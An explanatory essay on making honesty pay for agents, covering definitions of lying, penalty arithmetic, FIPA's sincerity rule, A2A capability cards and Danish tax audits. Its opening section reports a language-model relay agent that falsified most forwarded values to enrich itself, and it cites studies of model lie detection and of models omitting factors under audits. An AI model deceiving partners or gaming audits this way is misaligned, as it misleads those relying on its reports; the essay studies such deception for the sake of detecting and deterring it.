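# Deterring dishonest agents without trusting what they say about themselves

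## What counts as a lie, and when punishment deters one

Deterring dishonesty among agents means arranging rewards and penalties so that an agent does better by reporting truthfully than by reporting falsely. The agents may be people, ordinary programs or language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that now plan, negotiate and delegate work to one another. A report here means anything an agent tells others about the world, its work, its plans or itself. Economists have studied penalties since Jeremy Bentham wrote about deterrence in 1789, and philosophers have argued for much longer about what a lie is. The two lines of work are hard to combine because, on most definitions, a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which the people imposing the penalty cannot see.

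A small experiment shows the difficulty. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents explore a grid whose cells held hidden values from −1 (a hazard) to 2. Each round, a coordinator picked four cells and sent them, with their true values, to a relay agent. The relay passed the cells on, with a value for each, to a partner that had no map or other source of information. The partner chose a cell, then the relay chose from the rest and told the coordinator what both had picked. The relay and its partner had the same two goals, the team's score first and their own score second.

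The relay altered values in all eight trials. Of the 128 values it passed on, 72 (56.2%) were false, and the rate in individual trials ranged from 37.5% to 75%. In the first round of one trial, it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The partner took the cell worth 1, and the relay took the cell worth 2. The team scored 3, as it would have if the two had swapped cells, so the relay lost nothing on its first goal and gained a point on its second. The other three rounds went the same way, and the relay ended with 8 points to its partner's 4.

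### False reports, lies and broken promises

All 72 altered values are false reports, meaning they do not match the facts, whatever the agent believed. Counting them required comparing the reported values with the true ones.

A lie takes more. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, collects the conditions that most philosophers accept and tries them on an estate agent showing a customer round a flat. The agent must make a statement, address it to someone, believe it false, and intend the listener to believe it. An agent who honestly but wrongly thinks the flat was recently renovated has not lied by saying so. An agent who praises bad parquet to a customer who turns out to be a carpenter has lied, even though the carpenter sees through it. Of the formal definitions of lying in the review, only one, by Sakama and colleagues,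 meets every condition:

C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

Agent i lies to agent j if i communicates p to j, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. This definition doesn't require p to be false, so, oddly, a true statement can be a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors for language models, accepts this consequence and instructs a judging model to count a true statement as a lie if the assistant believed it was false.

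The relay very probably lied, since its input contained the true values and it had no need to guess. *Telling FIBS* (2026) calls such falsehoods "contextual" because the transcript alone is enough to establish what the model believed. In the trial described above, all eight false values either raised a cell worth 1 or lowered a cell worth 2, a pattern that careless copying is unlikely to produce. That the relay lied is still an inference from what it had read and what it stood to gain. The figure of 72 does not depend on this inference, and some of the 72 may be accidental errors.

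Researchers have tried to weaken the belief requirement. *Telling FIBS* drops the requirement of an intention to deceive and looks only for statements that a model believes false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the same change and finds it insufficient, because "known falsehood" is still a claim about belief. Training can make a model produce a false sentence that has little to do with what the model believes.

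A broken promise, like a false report, can be identified without knowing what the agent believed. The agent makes a commitment, a publicly recorded obligation that others can see it keep or break, and then doesn't keep it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), four language models played games in groups of three to five agents. Each model's prompt included its own public announcement and the number of others who had announced the same, and the model then chose its actual move. The paper reports average "lying rates" from 54.0% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. But a model that meant its announcement and changed course on learning what the others had announced broke its promise without lying.

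### Why an agent's word for its own honesty adds nothing

The grid experiment had the relay tell the coordinator what it had forwarded. This is a self-report, an agent's statement about its own beliefs, intentions or conduct.

Suppose the coordinator thinks that six in ten relays are honest, and asks each relay whether it passed the values on unchanged. The honest relays say yes, and so do the dishonest ones, because lying carries no penalty and a "no" would end their advantage. Since every relay gives the same answer, the coordinator learns nothing about which ones are honest. An answer is evidence of honesty only if honest agents give it more often than dishonest ones do.

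Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and that senders lose nothing by sending. Such messages can be useful when neither side has a reason to mislead, as when two people who want to attend the same event tell each other where they are going. But when the speaker profits from the listener's false belief, a message is credible only if sending it is worse for a liar than for an honest speaker. A warranty meets this condition because it costs the maker of a shoddy product more than the maker of a sound one. A rule that an agent may assert only what it believes, called a sincerity condition, does not create that difference unless someone can tell when an agent breaks it.

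### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty can create the difference. Let g be what an agent gains by lying and p the detection rate, the probability that the system catches a lie. Let q be the false alarm rate, the probability that it treats an honest report as a lie. F is the penalty: everything an agent loses when the system judges that it lied, including any gain taken back. A liar can expect g − pF. An honest agent can expect −qF, because false alarms cost it the same F. Honesty pays when −qF ≥ g − pF, which rearranges to

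(p − q)F ≥ g.

In the grid experiment, nobody compared the relay's values with the true ones or penalised it. The expected penalty for lying was therefore zero, so a gain of one point was enough to make lying worthwhile.

Suppose a lie gains an agent g = 10, and the checks flag liars at a rate of p = 0.3 and honest agents at a rate of q = 0.05. The gap between the rates is 0.25, so the penalty F must be at least 40, and honest agents lose an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 per report. If q rises to 0.25 while p stays at 0.3, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and F must be at least 200. Honest agents then lose an average of 50 per report, five times what a liar gains from the lie. If q rises to equal p, no penalty can deter lying.

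The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, derive the same condition by starting with the chance that an offender comes to the authorities' notice, then allowing for wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions. The first set of figures above would arise if inspectors examined 40% of reports, cleared a quarter of the liars they examined and condemned an eighth of the honest agents they examined. Both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. Wrongful convictions also drive people out of the activity altogether, and an agent that loses 50 every time it reports honestly has good reason to stop reporting.

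Checking more often does not reduce honest agents' average loss. If inspectors with the same error rates examined 80% of reports, p would be 0.6 and q would be 0.1. The necessary penalty would fall to 20, but honest agents would still lose an average of 2 per report. At the smallest penalty that works, their average loss is qg/(p − q). For a given g, this depends only on the ratio of p to q, which checking more often leaves unchanged, so only more accurate checks reduce the loss.

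Checking more often with a smaller penalty can leave the expected loss unchanged, as when a one-in-twenty chance of losing 40 becomes a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, but the choice still matters to whoever designs the system. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that an authority can save money by catching fewer offenders and raising the fine enough to keep the expected fine the same. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) applies this argument to firms that screen applicants, some of whom misrepresent themselves, and assumes that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. A firm that does not bear that harm chooses more severe penalties and fewer checks than a planner who takes it into account.

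What F includes also matters. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a shared ledger for supply chains on which each company deposits a stake S and can lose it for contradicting itself. Its condition for deterring a single liar is S > g(1 − p)/p. With g = 10 and p = 0.3, the stake must exceed about 23.3. That is enough because an exposed liar also forfeits the gain, for a total loss of about 33.3. If liars kept their gains, the stake alone would have to exceed 33.3.

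#### Agents that misjudge the risk, and agents with nothing to lose

Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of p. Polinsky and Shavell note that people may not know how often the authorities look, and may take a while to notice when they start looking harder. Similarly, a sound audit rule loses much of its effect when its subjects do not understand it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models chose among truthful and untruthful reports on the factors behind an answer, under two audit rules. One rule rewarded leaving factors out. Under the other, the chance of an audit did not depend on the report, and the truthful report had the highest expected payoff. When a table listed the expected payoff of each choice, the models overwhelmingly left factors out under the first rule and told the truth under the second. They chose the truthful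 report much less often when they had only a description of the rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves.

Some agents may not respond to penalties as expected, even when they can see them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used language-model agents to repeat a human experiment in which players contribute tokens and, in one condition, can punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the agents', by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model. The experiment dealt with stinginess rather than lying, but its result is a reason to test penalties on software agents before assuming they work as they do on people.

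Some agents cannot be made to lose F. An employee with few assets cannot pay a large fine, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the authorities should fine the employer for at least the part the employee cannot pay. An AI agent is harder still to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that an agent under sanction can copy itself and obtain new credentials. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing the underlying model instead would affect every other instance of it, including those that did nothing wrong. Penalizing the agent's owner works only if there is an owner who can be reached, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that owners may be dead, abroad, hard to find or without money.

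*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring registered capital or insurance before an agent may operate. A deposit solves the collection problem, since the system already holds the money, but it caps F at the size of the deposit. In the first example above, a deposit of 30 would leave lying profitable unless the agent had something else to lose.

### Where evidence of a lie can come from

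The values of p and q depend on what evidence the system uses. The most direct evidence is outward, meaning what agents did and what the records show. In the grid experiment, comparing the coordinator's message with the one the partner received would have exposed every altered value without any theory about the relay's beliefs, but only the relay held both messages. Cochinescu's ledger needs only two signed claims by the same company that cannot both be true, and it produced no false accusations in test runs on a single machine. However, it never catches a company whose lies are consistent, so for that company p is zero and the stake is irrelevant. Outward evidence also does not settle whether a false report was a lie or a mistake, which matters wherever the penalty is meant only for liars.

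Self-reports are the second source, and they are more reliable when the agent has no reason to distort its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses them to find out what a language model believes. It asks a neutral question three times, adds two questions on related details, and credits the model with a belief only if all the answers agree. The model lies if it then contradicts that belief. A model whose neutral answers disagree cannot count as having lied, which avoids treating confusion as dishonesty but could let a deceptive model escape detection by answering inconsistently.

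The remaining source is the agent's internal state, which can be read without asking the agent anything when it is a language model whose inner workings are open to inspection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) replayed roughly 5,000 transcripts through each of four such models. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to the words of its reply, along with its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A small classifier then learned from labelled examples to sort lies from honest replies. A reply was labelled a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. The classifier never questions the model, but its training labels still depend on comparing the model's answers with one another, and on lies told on instruction. The study therefore also tested each classifier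 on other kinds of lies, such as a model claiming the opposite of its own established description of itself.

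## The FIPA agent language and its uncheckable sincerity rule

In the 1990s, computer scientists expected programs from different companies to meet on networks, ask one another for information and strike deals. The programs would need an agent communication language, a common language in which each kind of message had a fixed meaning. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association registered in Geneva, set out to standardise one, and by January 2000 it had 56 members from 17 countries. Its standard included a sincerity condition, which allowed an agent to inform another of something only if the sender believed it. For most programs, nobody could say what would count as obeying this condition.

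The designers of these languages borrowed from speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action. A message therefore has content, such as "it is raining", and a label for what the sender is doing with it, such as informing or requesting. An early language, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), explained its labels in loose English. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget gave an example of the trouble this caused in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*. KQML had a label for denying another message, but an agent that denied a "tell" might mean that it never sent the message or that it did not believe the content. They also found no label for making a promise.

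Defining the labels by the sender's state of mind was supposed to remove such ambiguities. In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin proposed a definition of this kind for KQML's "tell". *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) reproduces the definition, which requires the sender to believe the content and to know that the receiver wants to know that the sender believes it. Sadek and colleagues at France Télécom had a more thorough system, Arcol. Its rules also applied to listeners. An agent that observed a message had to conclude that the sender met the conditions for sending it and therefore believed the content.

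Arcol came from software that talked with people who called telephone services. One company wrote the program and the only other party was a customer, so assuming sincerity carried little risk. Sadek and colleagues also said they could guarantee that the software followed the rules, because a logic engine made its decisions by working directly on statements about beliefs and intentions. FIPA based its standard on Arcol, and so extended the same rules to programs that worked in other ways and served competing owners.

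### What "inform" required of the sender

FIPA (2002) set three conditions in the final version of its library of message types. An agent i that informs an agent j of a proposition φ must hold φ to be true, must intend j to believe it too, and must not think that j already has a view on the matter. In symbols, the preconditions are

B<sub>i</sub> φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub> φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub> φ)

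B<sub>i</sub> φ is the sincerity condition. Bif<sub>j</sub> φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif<sub>j</sub> φ means that j thinks one of them is more likely but isn't sure. The formula omits the intention because a general axiom of Arcol's logic already covers it. Under that axiom, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends the act's effect, which for "inform" is B<sub>j</sub> φ.

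These conditions closely resemble Sakama and colleagues' definition of a lie, except that an agent using FIPA's "inform" must believe what it communicates. Checking whether an agent complies with "inform" is therefore at least as hard as checking whether it lies.

FIPA's example is a message that it is raining today. The receiving agent may conclude that the sender believes this and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes it is raining depends on how much it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable, which is odd in a language whose rules already require sincerity. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledged that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and said such cases were outside the specification's scope.

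FIPA treated promises the same way, so an agent that agrees to do something is informing the other agent that it intends to do it. In an example from an earlier version of the library (FIPA 2000), a scheduling program asks a robot to deliver a box, and the robot agrees but gives the job low priority. If the box never arrives, the robot has broken no rule of the language, provided that it intended to deliver the box when it agreed.

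The definitions were binding. An agent did not have to use "inform", but if it did, it had to follow FIPA's definition.

### Does Avi believe that it is raining?

The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticized this approach in 1998 with the example of an agent, Avi, that tells another agent, Bob, that it is raining. To check whether Avi has followed the standard, an inspector must find out whether Avi believes it is raining. The inspector could search Avi's code for the word "raining" in a data structure labelled "beliefs", but most working programs have no such structure, so this test would rule them out. It would also reveal little about programs that do have one, because two agents with identical lists of beliefs can behave differently if the rest of their code differs. If the inspector doesn't require an explicit list, anyone can attribute any belief to Avi and nobody can refute it.

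Avi's actions also can't settle whether it believes that it is raining. It might close a window after sending the message because it believes this, or because it closes the windows every day at six. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* accepts that an observer might infer an agent's beliefs from its later messages and actions, but only with strong assumptions about how the agent is built and behaves. The MASK Benchmark makes such an assumption when it treats a language model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. An observer who meets an unknown company's agent in a marketplace has little basis for an assumption of this kind.

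With only the designer's word left to go on, Avi counts as compliant if its designer says so in the documentation. A comment in the code saying that the program is correct would serve just as well. Either statement is still a self-report, made by the designer instead of the agent, and a dishonest designer would write the same thing as an honest one.

The rules also restricted honest agents. Suppose Avi and Bob have finished haggling and Avi wants to close the deal by repeating the price. Arcol's rules don't allow Avi to "inform" Bob of the price, because Avi believes Bob already knows it.

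Singh's argument concerns a standard for programs of unknown design. When an exchange goes wrong, such a standard has to let people establish which party broke the rules. The argument leaves open whether programs have beliefs.

### Languages that can be verified, and what they cost

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restated the difficulty as a problem in program verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs meet their specifications. The task is to decide whether a program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it uses the language. The grammar of its messages is trivial to check, but checking their meaning requires proving that the program meets specifications such as "the sender must believe the content". Computer scientists know how to prove that a program meets a specification, but this proof needs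 a definition of belief that applies to programs, and nobody had one for beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind. Without one, even a verifier with the full code would not know what to prove, and an outside observer sees only the messages.

Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with knowledge, in a sense that computer scientists had already worked out for programs. At any moment a program has reached some line of its code and its variables have certain values. The program knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which it could be at that line with those values. The rule for "inform" then becomes

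do<sub>i</sub>(inform<sub>i,j</sub>(φ)) ⇒ K<sub>i</sub> φ

which means that whenever i informs j of φ, i knows φ. Wooldridge demonstrates the idea on a program of eight lines. The program sets a variable x to 5, undertakes not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7, and adds 1 to x until it is greater than 6. It then informs another agent that x is greater than 6. A program knows the values of its own variables, and x is 7 when the message goes out, so the program has told the other agent something it knows and has kept its undertaking.

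Since nobody can know something false, every false "inform" breaks this rule, whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The rule would also forbid many useful reports. An agent whose rain sensor occasionally sticks could never report rain, because it could be in the same state on a dry day and so does not know, in this sense, that it is raining. Checking the rule also requires the agent's program, which its owner may want to keep secret, and a proof that Wooldridge calls "somewhat lengthy" even for an eight-line program.

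Vieira and colleagues, including Wooldridge, still defined the meaning of messages in terms of belief, but only for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which every agent has an explicit set of beliefs that changes as it perceives its surroundings. Whether such an agent believes that it is raining has a definite answer. But if a company fits an old booking system with a FIPA interface so that agents can use it, there is still no definition of what the system believes, so no one can prove that it is sincere.

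### Messages as public commitments

Singh's alternative was to define a message between agents by what it publicly commits the sender to. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they had in mind, and a customer who clicks "submit" has authorised a payment. Singh writes C(x, y, G, p) for a commitment that agent x owes to agent y, within a group G, that p is or will be true. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh holds that a speaker claims with every message that it is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is in a position to make it, and he treats each of these claims as a commitment.

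| Claim | Avi informs Bob that it is raining | Avi promises Bob plums by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | It is raining | The plums will arrive by Friday |
| Sincerity | Avi believes that it is raining | Avi intends to deliver the plums |
| Standing | Avi has reason to know that it is raining | Avi can make happen what it promises |

Suppose Avi makes the promise on a Monday. An observer, who may be another agent in the system, records that Avi owes Bob plums by Friday. If the plums arrive, the observer strikes out the entry. Avi may try to cancel, but its commitments to the group limit this, for example by requiring it to offer Bob something else. If Friday passes with no plums and no valid cancellation, Avi has broken its promise, and the observer can establish this without judging what Avi intended on Monday. The deadline is essential because Singh's general formula for a promise requires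 only that the promised thing happen eventually, and no record, however long, can show that it never will.

When Avi informs Bob that it is raining, Avi has nothing to carry out, but the observer records that Avi is answerable to Bob for the truth of the claim. Nothing more happens until someone challenges it. If Bob challenges the claim and a weather station's log shows a dry day, Avi has broken its commitment, whether it lied or had a faulty sensor. Avi is also answerable for its sincerity, but Singh concedes that nobody can safely judge sincerity in an open system, where agents come from many sources and serve different interests.

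If nobody challenges Avi's false report, it stands, and Singh suggests that unchallenged claims become a consensus to which the whole group is committed. The detection rate p is then the chance that someone challenges a false assertion and can show that it is false. If listeners challenge one assertion in twenty and expose every false one they challenge, p is 0.05, and the penalty must be at least twenty times the gain from the lie, even with no false alarms. The partner in the grid experiment had no grounds for challenging the relay.

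A record of commitments also contains no penalty for breaking them. It shows which agents broke their word, but whether agents keep their word depends on what they stand to lose by breaking it, in reputation or otherwise.

### Keeping belief in the language

Some researchers were reluctant to give up mental concepts, because an agent still has to decide what to say, and the available theories of that decision rely on beliefs and intentions. *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006) tried to keep these concepts by separating having a belief from expressing one. It calls information "grounded" for a group when members have publicly expressed it and all have accepted it as true. The information stays grounded even if some members privately disagree, as long as they do not show it.

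Their version of "inform" places no condition on the sender's private beliefs. The sender must not have already told the group whether it believes the content, and the listeners must not have made their own views known. Once the sender has spoken, it is grounded for everyone present that the sender believes the content. Listeners may privately think that the sender lied, but they cannot deny that it has committed itself. Groundedness records less than Singh's system does. If one agent asks another to pass the salt, a theory of commitments typically gives the second agent a conditional commitment to pass it, while groundedness records only that the first has expressed a wish.

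An observer can check these conditions from a transcript, and will catch an agent that contradicts itself in front of the same audience. In an example from Gaudou and colleagues, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart but tells agent 1 that agent 2 is not smart. When agent 2 joins the conversation, agent 0 tells them both that agent 2 is smart. Agent 0 has broken no rule, because the pair and the trio count as different groups. This is deliberate, so that two agents can keep a private conversation separate from a public one. Cochinescu's shared ledger would expose the contradiction, but neither the ledger nor groundedness catches a liar who tells everyone the same story.

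Pitt and Mamdani (2000), in *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication*, proposed removing the sincerity condition from the binding part of the standard and keeping it as a guideline for agents that cooperate. They distinguish what a message means by itself from what it means in a particular conversation or application, and argue that this distinction reveals the legal implications of agents' messages. A standard could then define what it is to quote a price, while marketplace rules, and ultimately the law, would determine the consequences of quoting a false one. Courts do consider what a speaker believed, in cases such as fraud, but they do so afterwards, with evidence and the power to question the people responsible.

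### Agents that advertise their own abilities

The protocols that connect today's language-model agents have dropped the sincerity condition. One of them, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), lets one agent find another and delegate work to it. Google proposed A2A in 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation later that year, according to specification.website's *a2a agent cards*. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, description and skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls the card a "self-describing manifest". Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and need not reveal how they think or plan.

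The card is a self-report. In a sample from the Agentic AI Foundation, the publisher types in the agent's skill, "Say hi". Publishers can add a cryptographic signature, which specification.website lists as an optional field. A signature helps a caller confirm who issued the card, but a publisher can just as easily sign a card that exaggerates.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, examined capability advertisements in A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which models call outside tools. They contain instructions for using a capability but no fields for how often the results are correct, which inputs cause trouble, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. Mittal traces the omission to an older assumption, which FIPA's tradition largely shared, that agents cooperate and describe their abilities truthfully.

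In Mittal's main example, an agent reviewing a contract delegates the summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who compensates whom for losses. It chooses an agent whose card advertises this skill, and that agent returns a fluent but wrong summary. The chosen agent may have sincerely overestimated its ability. If so, its card was false but not a lie, and FIPA's sincerity condition would not have helped even if it could have been enforced. Errors also accumulate when agents delegate in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

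The "lemons" in the title are bad used cars. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, so the sellers of good products withdraw and the average falls. Mittal argues that agents face the same problem. Their advertisements are cheap talk, so callers trust all providers equally. A provider that spends money on reliability then earns no more than one that does not, so providers stop spending or the good ones leave.

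To prevent this, Mittal proposes that providers back their claims with test results that others can reproduce, and that callers set tasks whose answers they already know. A shared log would preserve each agent's history. Let g again be the gain from a false claim, and let c be an unreliable provider's cost of keeping up the claim through tests and repeated dealings. Exaggeration is unprofitable when c > g. Here c replaces the expected penalty pF, but the provider bears some of c before anyone catches a lie, because passing a genuine test costs an incapable agent more than a capable one.

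Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which reliable providers succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, so g is 0.37. Half the providers start out reliable. When callers simply believe advertisements, almost no provider still invests in reliability after a few rounds. When c is 1.5 times g, callers get correct results nearly 92% of the time, and 58% of providers invest. As c rises past g, the share of providers that exaggerate drops from a majority to almost none. These figures follow from the assumptions, since the simulation involves no language models and Mittal took no measurements from real agent directories.

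The model also assumes that providers know how reliable their agents are. A provider that is sincerely mistaken does not weigh c against g, so raising c will not change what it advertises, although a failed test will still expose the mistake. Tests require tasks whose right answer someone already knows. Mittal concedes that perhaps no protocol can raise c above g where nobody can devise such tasks, or where a provider can escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

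## Danish tax returns checked against employers' and banks' reports

An agent's claim is easy to check when someone else already knows the right answer, as is the case for most income on Danish tax returns. Employers and banks report the wages and interest they pay to the tax authority, so an employee who leaves out part of a salary contradicts a figure the authority already has. The authority may learn of other income, such as a self-employed plumber's takings, only if the taxpayer declares it. Tax returns therefore show how people behave when the same authority can easily check some of their reports but barely check others.

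### What the audits found

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Inspectors normally audit returns that look suspicious, and a sample of those would exaggerate how much people cheat. The next year, the authority wrote to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that an audit was certain and others that they had an even chance of one.

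The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer declared. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites a 2012 study by the American tax authority that found a similar gap. In that study, the evasion rate was 56% for personal income with little or no third-party reporting and less than 5% for income with a lot of it.

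If honesty alone determined what people declared, they would either declare both kinds of income or try to hide both, so the gap suggests that much depends on opportunity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the self-employed have more income that only they declare, and they might be less honest to begin with or make more mistakes.

The letters help with these doubts because they were sent to people chosen at random. Both the threat of an audit and an audit the year before changed how much people declared of the income that nobody else reports, but neither affected the income that third parties report. Some people had evidently been leaving out income they could have declared. A warning may also make people more careful, but extra care would not raise the average income declared if honest mistakes overstate income as much as they understate it. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez mention a similar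 result from Chile, where Pomeranz found that threats of an audit had much less effect on sales that both the buyer and the seller had to report.

Kleven and colleagues also used the Danish data to test whether people evade more when tax rates are higher. Tax rates jump at certain incomes, so people just above and just below a threshold are similar but save different amounts by hiding one more krone. They found that higher rates increased evasion of income that only the taxpayer declares, but that this effect was small compared with people's legal responses to the same rates.

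In the deterrence condition, (p − q)F ≥ g, the tax rate affects g and the employer's report affects p. The effect on p helps explain why people cheat on their taxes less than expected. Tax authorities in rich countries audit few people and impose low penalties, so the standard economic model predicts far more cheating than occurs. Some economists credited patriotism, guilt or social norms for the difference, while Kleven, Kreiner and Saez credit the information that authorities have. For wages, the audit rate is a poor guide to p, because the authority can compare a worker's return with the employer's report without auditing anyone. When p is close to 1, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating. Norms may still matter where p is low. Americans declared some 44% of the income that third parties hardly reported, though fear of an audit may account for part of that.

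Checking one figure can also lead taxpayers to misreport another. According to the same review, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in Ecuador that third-party information may be less effective when taxpayers can make offsetting changes to items that are harder to verify. For example, a firm that has to report its full sales can inflate its costs.

### An auditor who decides case by case

Audits remain the main check on income that nobody else reports, and they cost money. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which a taxpayer decides whether to cheat and an auditor decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out a standard version in which an audit always exposes a cheat and never wrongly flags an honest taxpayer, so a cheat's chance of being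 caught equals the chance of being audited.

Suppose cheating gains the taxpayer g = 10 and the penalty is F = 50. If the auditor examines a share a of returns, cheating brings in 10 − 50a on average, so it is profitable only when the audit rate is below 0.2.

The auditor makes a similar calculation. Suppose an audit costs 3 and catching a cheat is worth 30. If a share x of taxpayers cheat, an audit brings in 30x − 3 on average, which is zero when 10% cheat. If fewer cheat, audits lose money, so the auditor stops and cheating becomes safe. If more cheat, the auditor gains by examining everyone, which makes cheating unprofitable. The only equilibrium is for 10% of taxpayers to cheat and the auditor to examine 20% of returns, because then neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

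The size of the penalty has no effect on how many people cheat. Doubling F to 100 leads the auditor to halve the audit rate to 0.1, and 10% of taxpayers still cheat. Halving the cost of an audit to 1.5, however, reduces cheating to 5%. The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but here the auditor chooses p and has no reason to keep it high once cheating is rare.

Real populations need not settle at these figures. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated taxpayers and inspectors who copy peers with better results. In very large populations, cheating and auditing rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminates either cheating or honesty. Cheating is more likely to disappear when penalties are high or, surprisingly, barely above the gain from cheating, so honesty is most at risk under medium penalties.

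When inspectors are very scarce compared with taxpayers, penalties no longer matter and the outcome depends on how common cheating is at the start. In the example above, if fewer than 10% of taxpayers cheat at first, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so the inspectors stop and everyone ends up cheating. If more than 10% cheat, all the inspectors become active and cheating dies out. The simulated inspectors can only copy one another, so once all of them have stopped, none can start again. A real tax authority could resume its audits, but it has the same reason to stop them.

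### Announcing the audit rate in advance

An auditor who can make a binding promise to examine 21% of returns avoids this problem. Cheating would then bring in 10 − 0.21 × 50 = −0.5 on average, so nobody who understood the odds would cheat. Suppose each cheat who escapes costs the treasury 30. Without the promise, the auditor spends 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per return on audits and loses 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 to undetected cheats, a total of 3. With the promise, the auditor spends 0.21 × 3 = 0.63 per return and loses nothing to cheats.

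The promise has to be binding because, once everyone is honest, each audit costs 3 and uncovers no cheating. An auditor who could skip audits unnoticed would do so, and taxpayers who expected this would cheat again. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. The Danish letters were announcements of this sort, although no tax authority could afford to audit half of all taxpayers every year.

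Whoever promises an audit rate must also care about the cheats who escape. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version of the game, inspectors gain from each catch but lose nothing when they miss a cheat. With the numbers above, such an inspector would prefer to announce a rate of 19%, just low enough to make everyone cheat, and earn an average of 0.19 × 27 = 5.13 per return. Auditors who are paid by the catch therefore should not set the audit rate.

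A fixed number of audits creates another difficulty if the people being inspected can keep track of how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game in which an inspector must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, an idea that goes back to Maschler in 1966, the other side obeys the law as long as visits remain. Suppose there is one visit for two days, and an offender loses as much when caught as they gain when they succeed. The inspector should then visit on the first day with probability one third. If the visit does fall on the first day, the offender knows that the second is safe and breaks the law. Tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to visit would also use one visit on average and would leave neither day safe, but the inspector would sometimes need two visits.

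Some audits miss cheating, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes this possibility in the game. If audits catch only half the cheats they examine, the auditor in the example has to promise an audit rate above 40% instead of 20%. If the auditor makes no promise, the share of taxpayers who cheat doubles to 20%, because each audit of a cheat is half as likely to detect the cheating.

*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification, points out that false alarms are in neither side's interest. They look especially bad when deterrence succeeds, because if nobody cheats, everyone the auditor condemns is innocent. Suppose audits catch every cheat but also condemn one in twenty of the honest taxpayers they examine. An audit rate of 22% would still deter cheating, but about one honest taxpayer in ninety would wrongly lose 50.

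### Checking only the reports that pay

An auditor can save money by working out which lies would be profitable. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies people who know their own resources, but others must pay to find out what those resources are. For example, a borrower might owe 50 and run a business that earns 20, 60 or 100 in a year. If the borrower pays 50, the lender accepts it without checking the accounts. If the borrower claims to have less, the lender pays to check them and takes whatever is there, up to 50.

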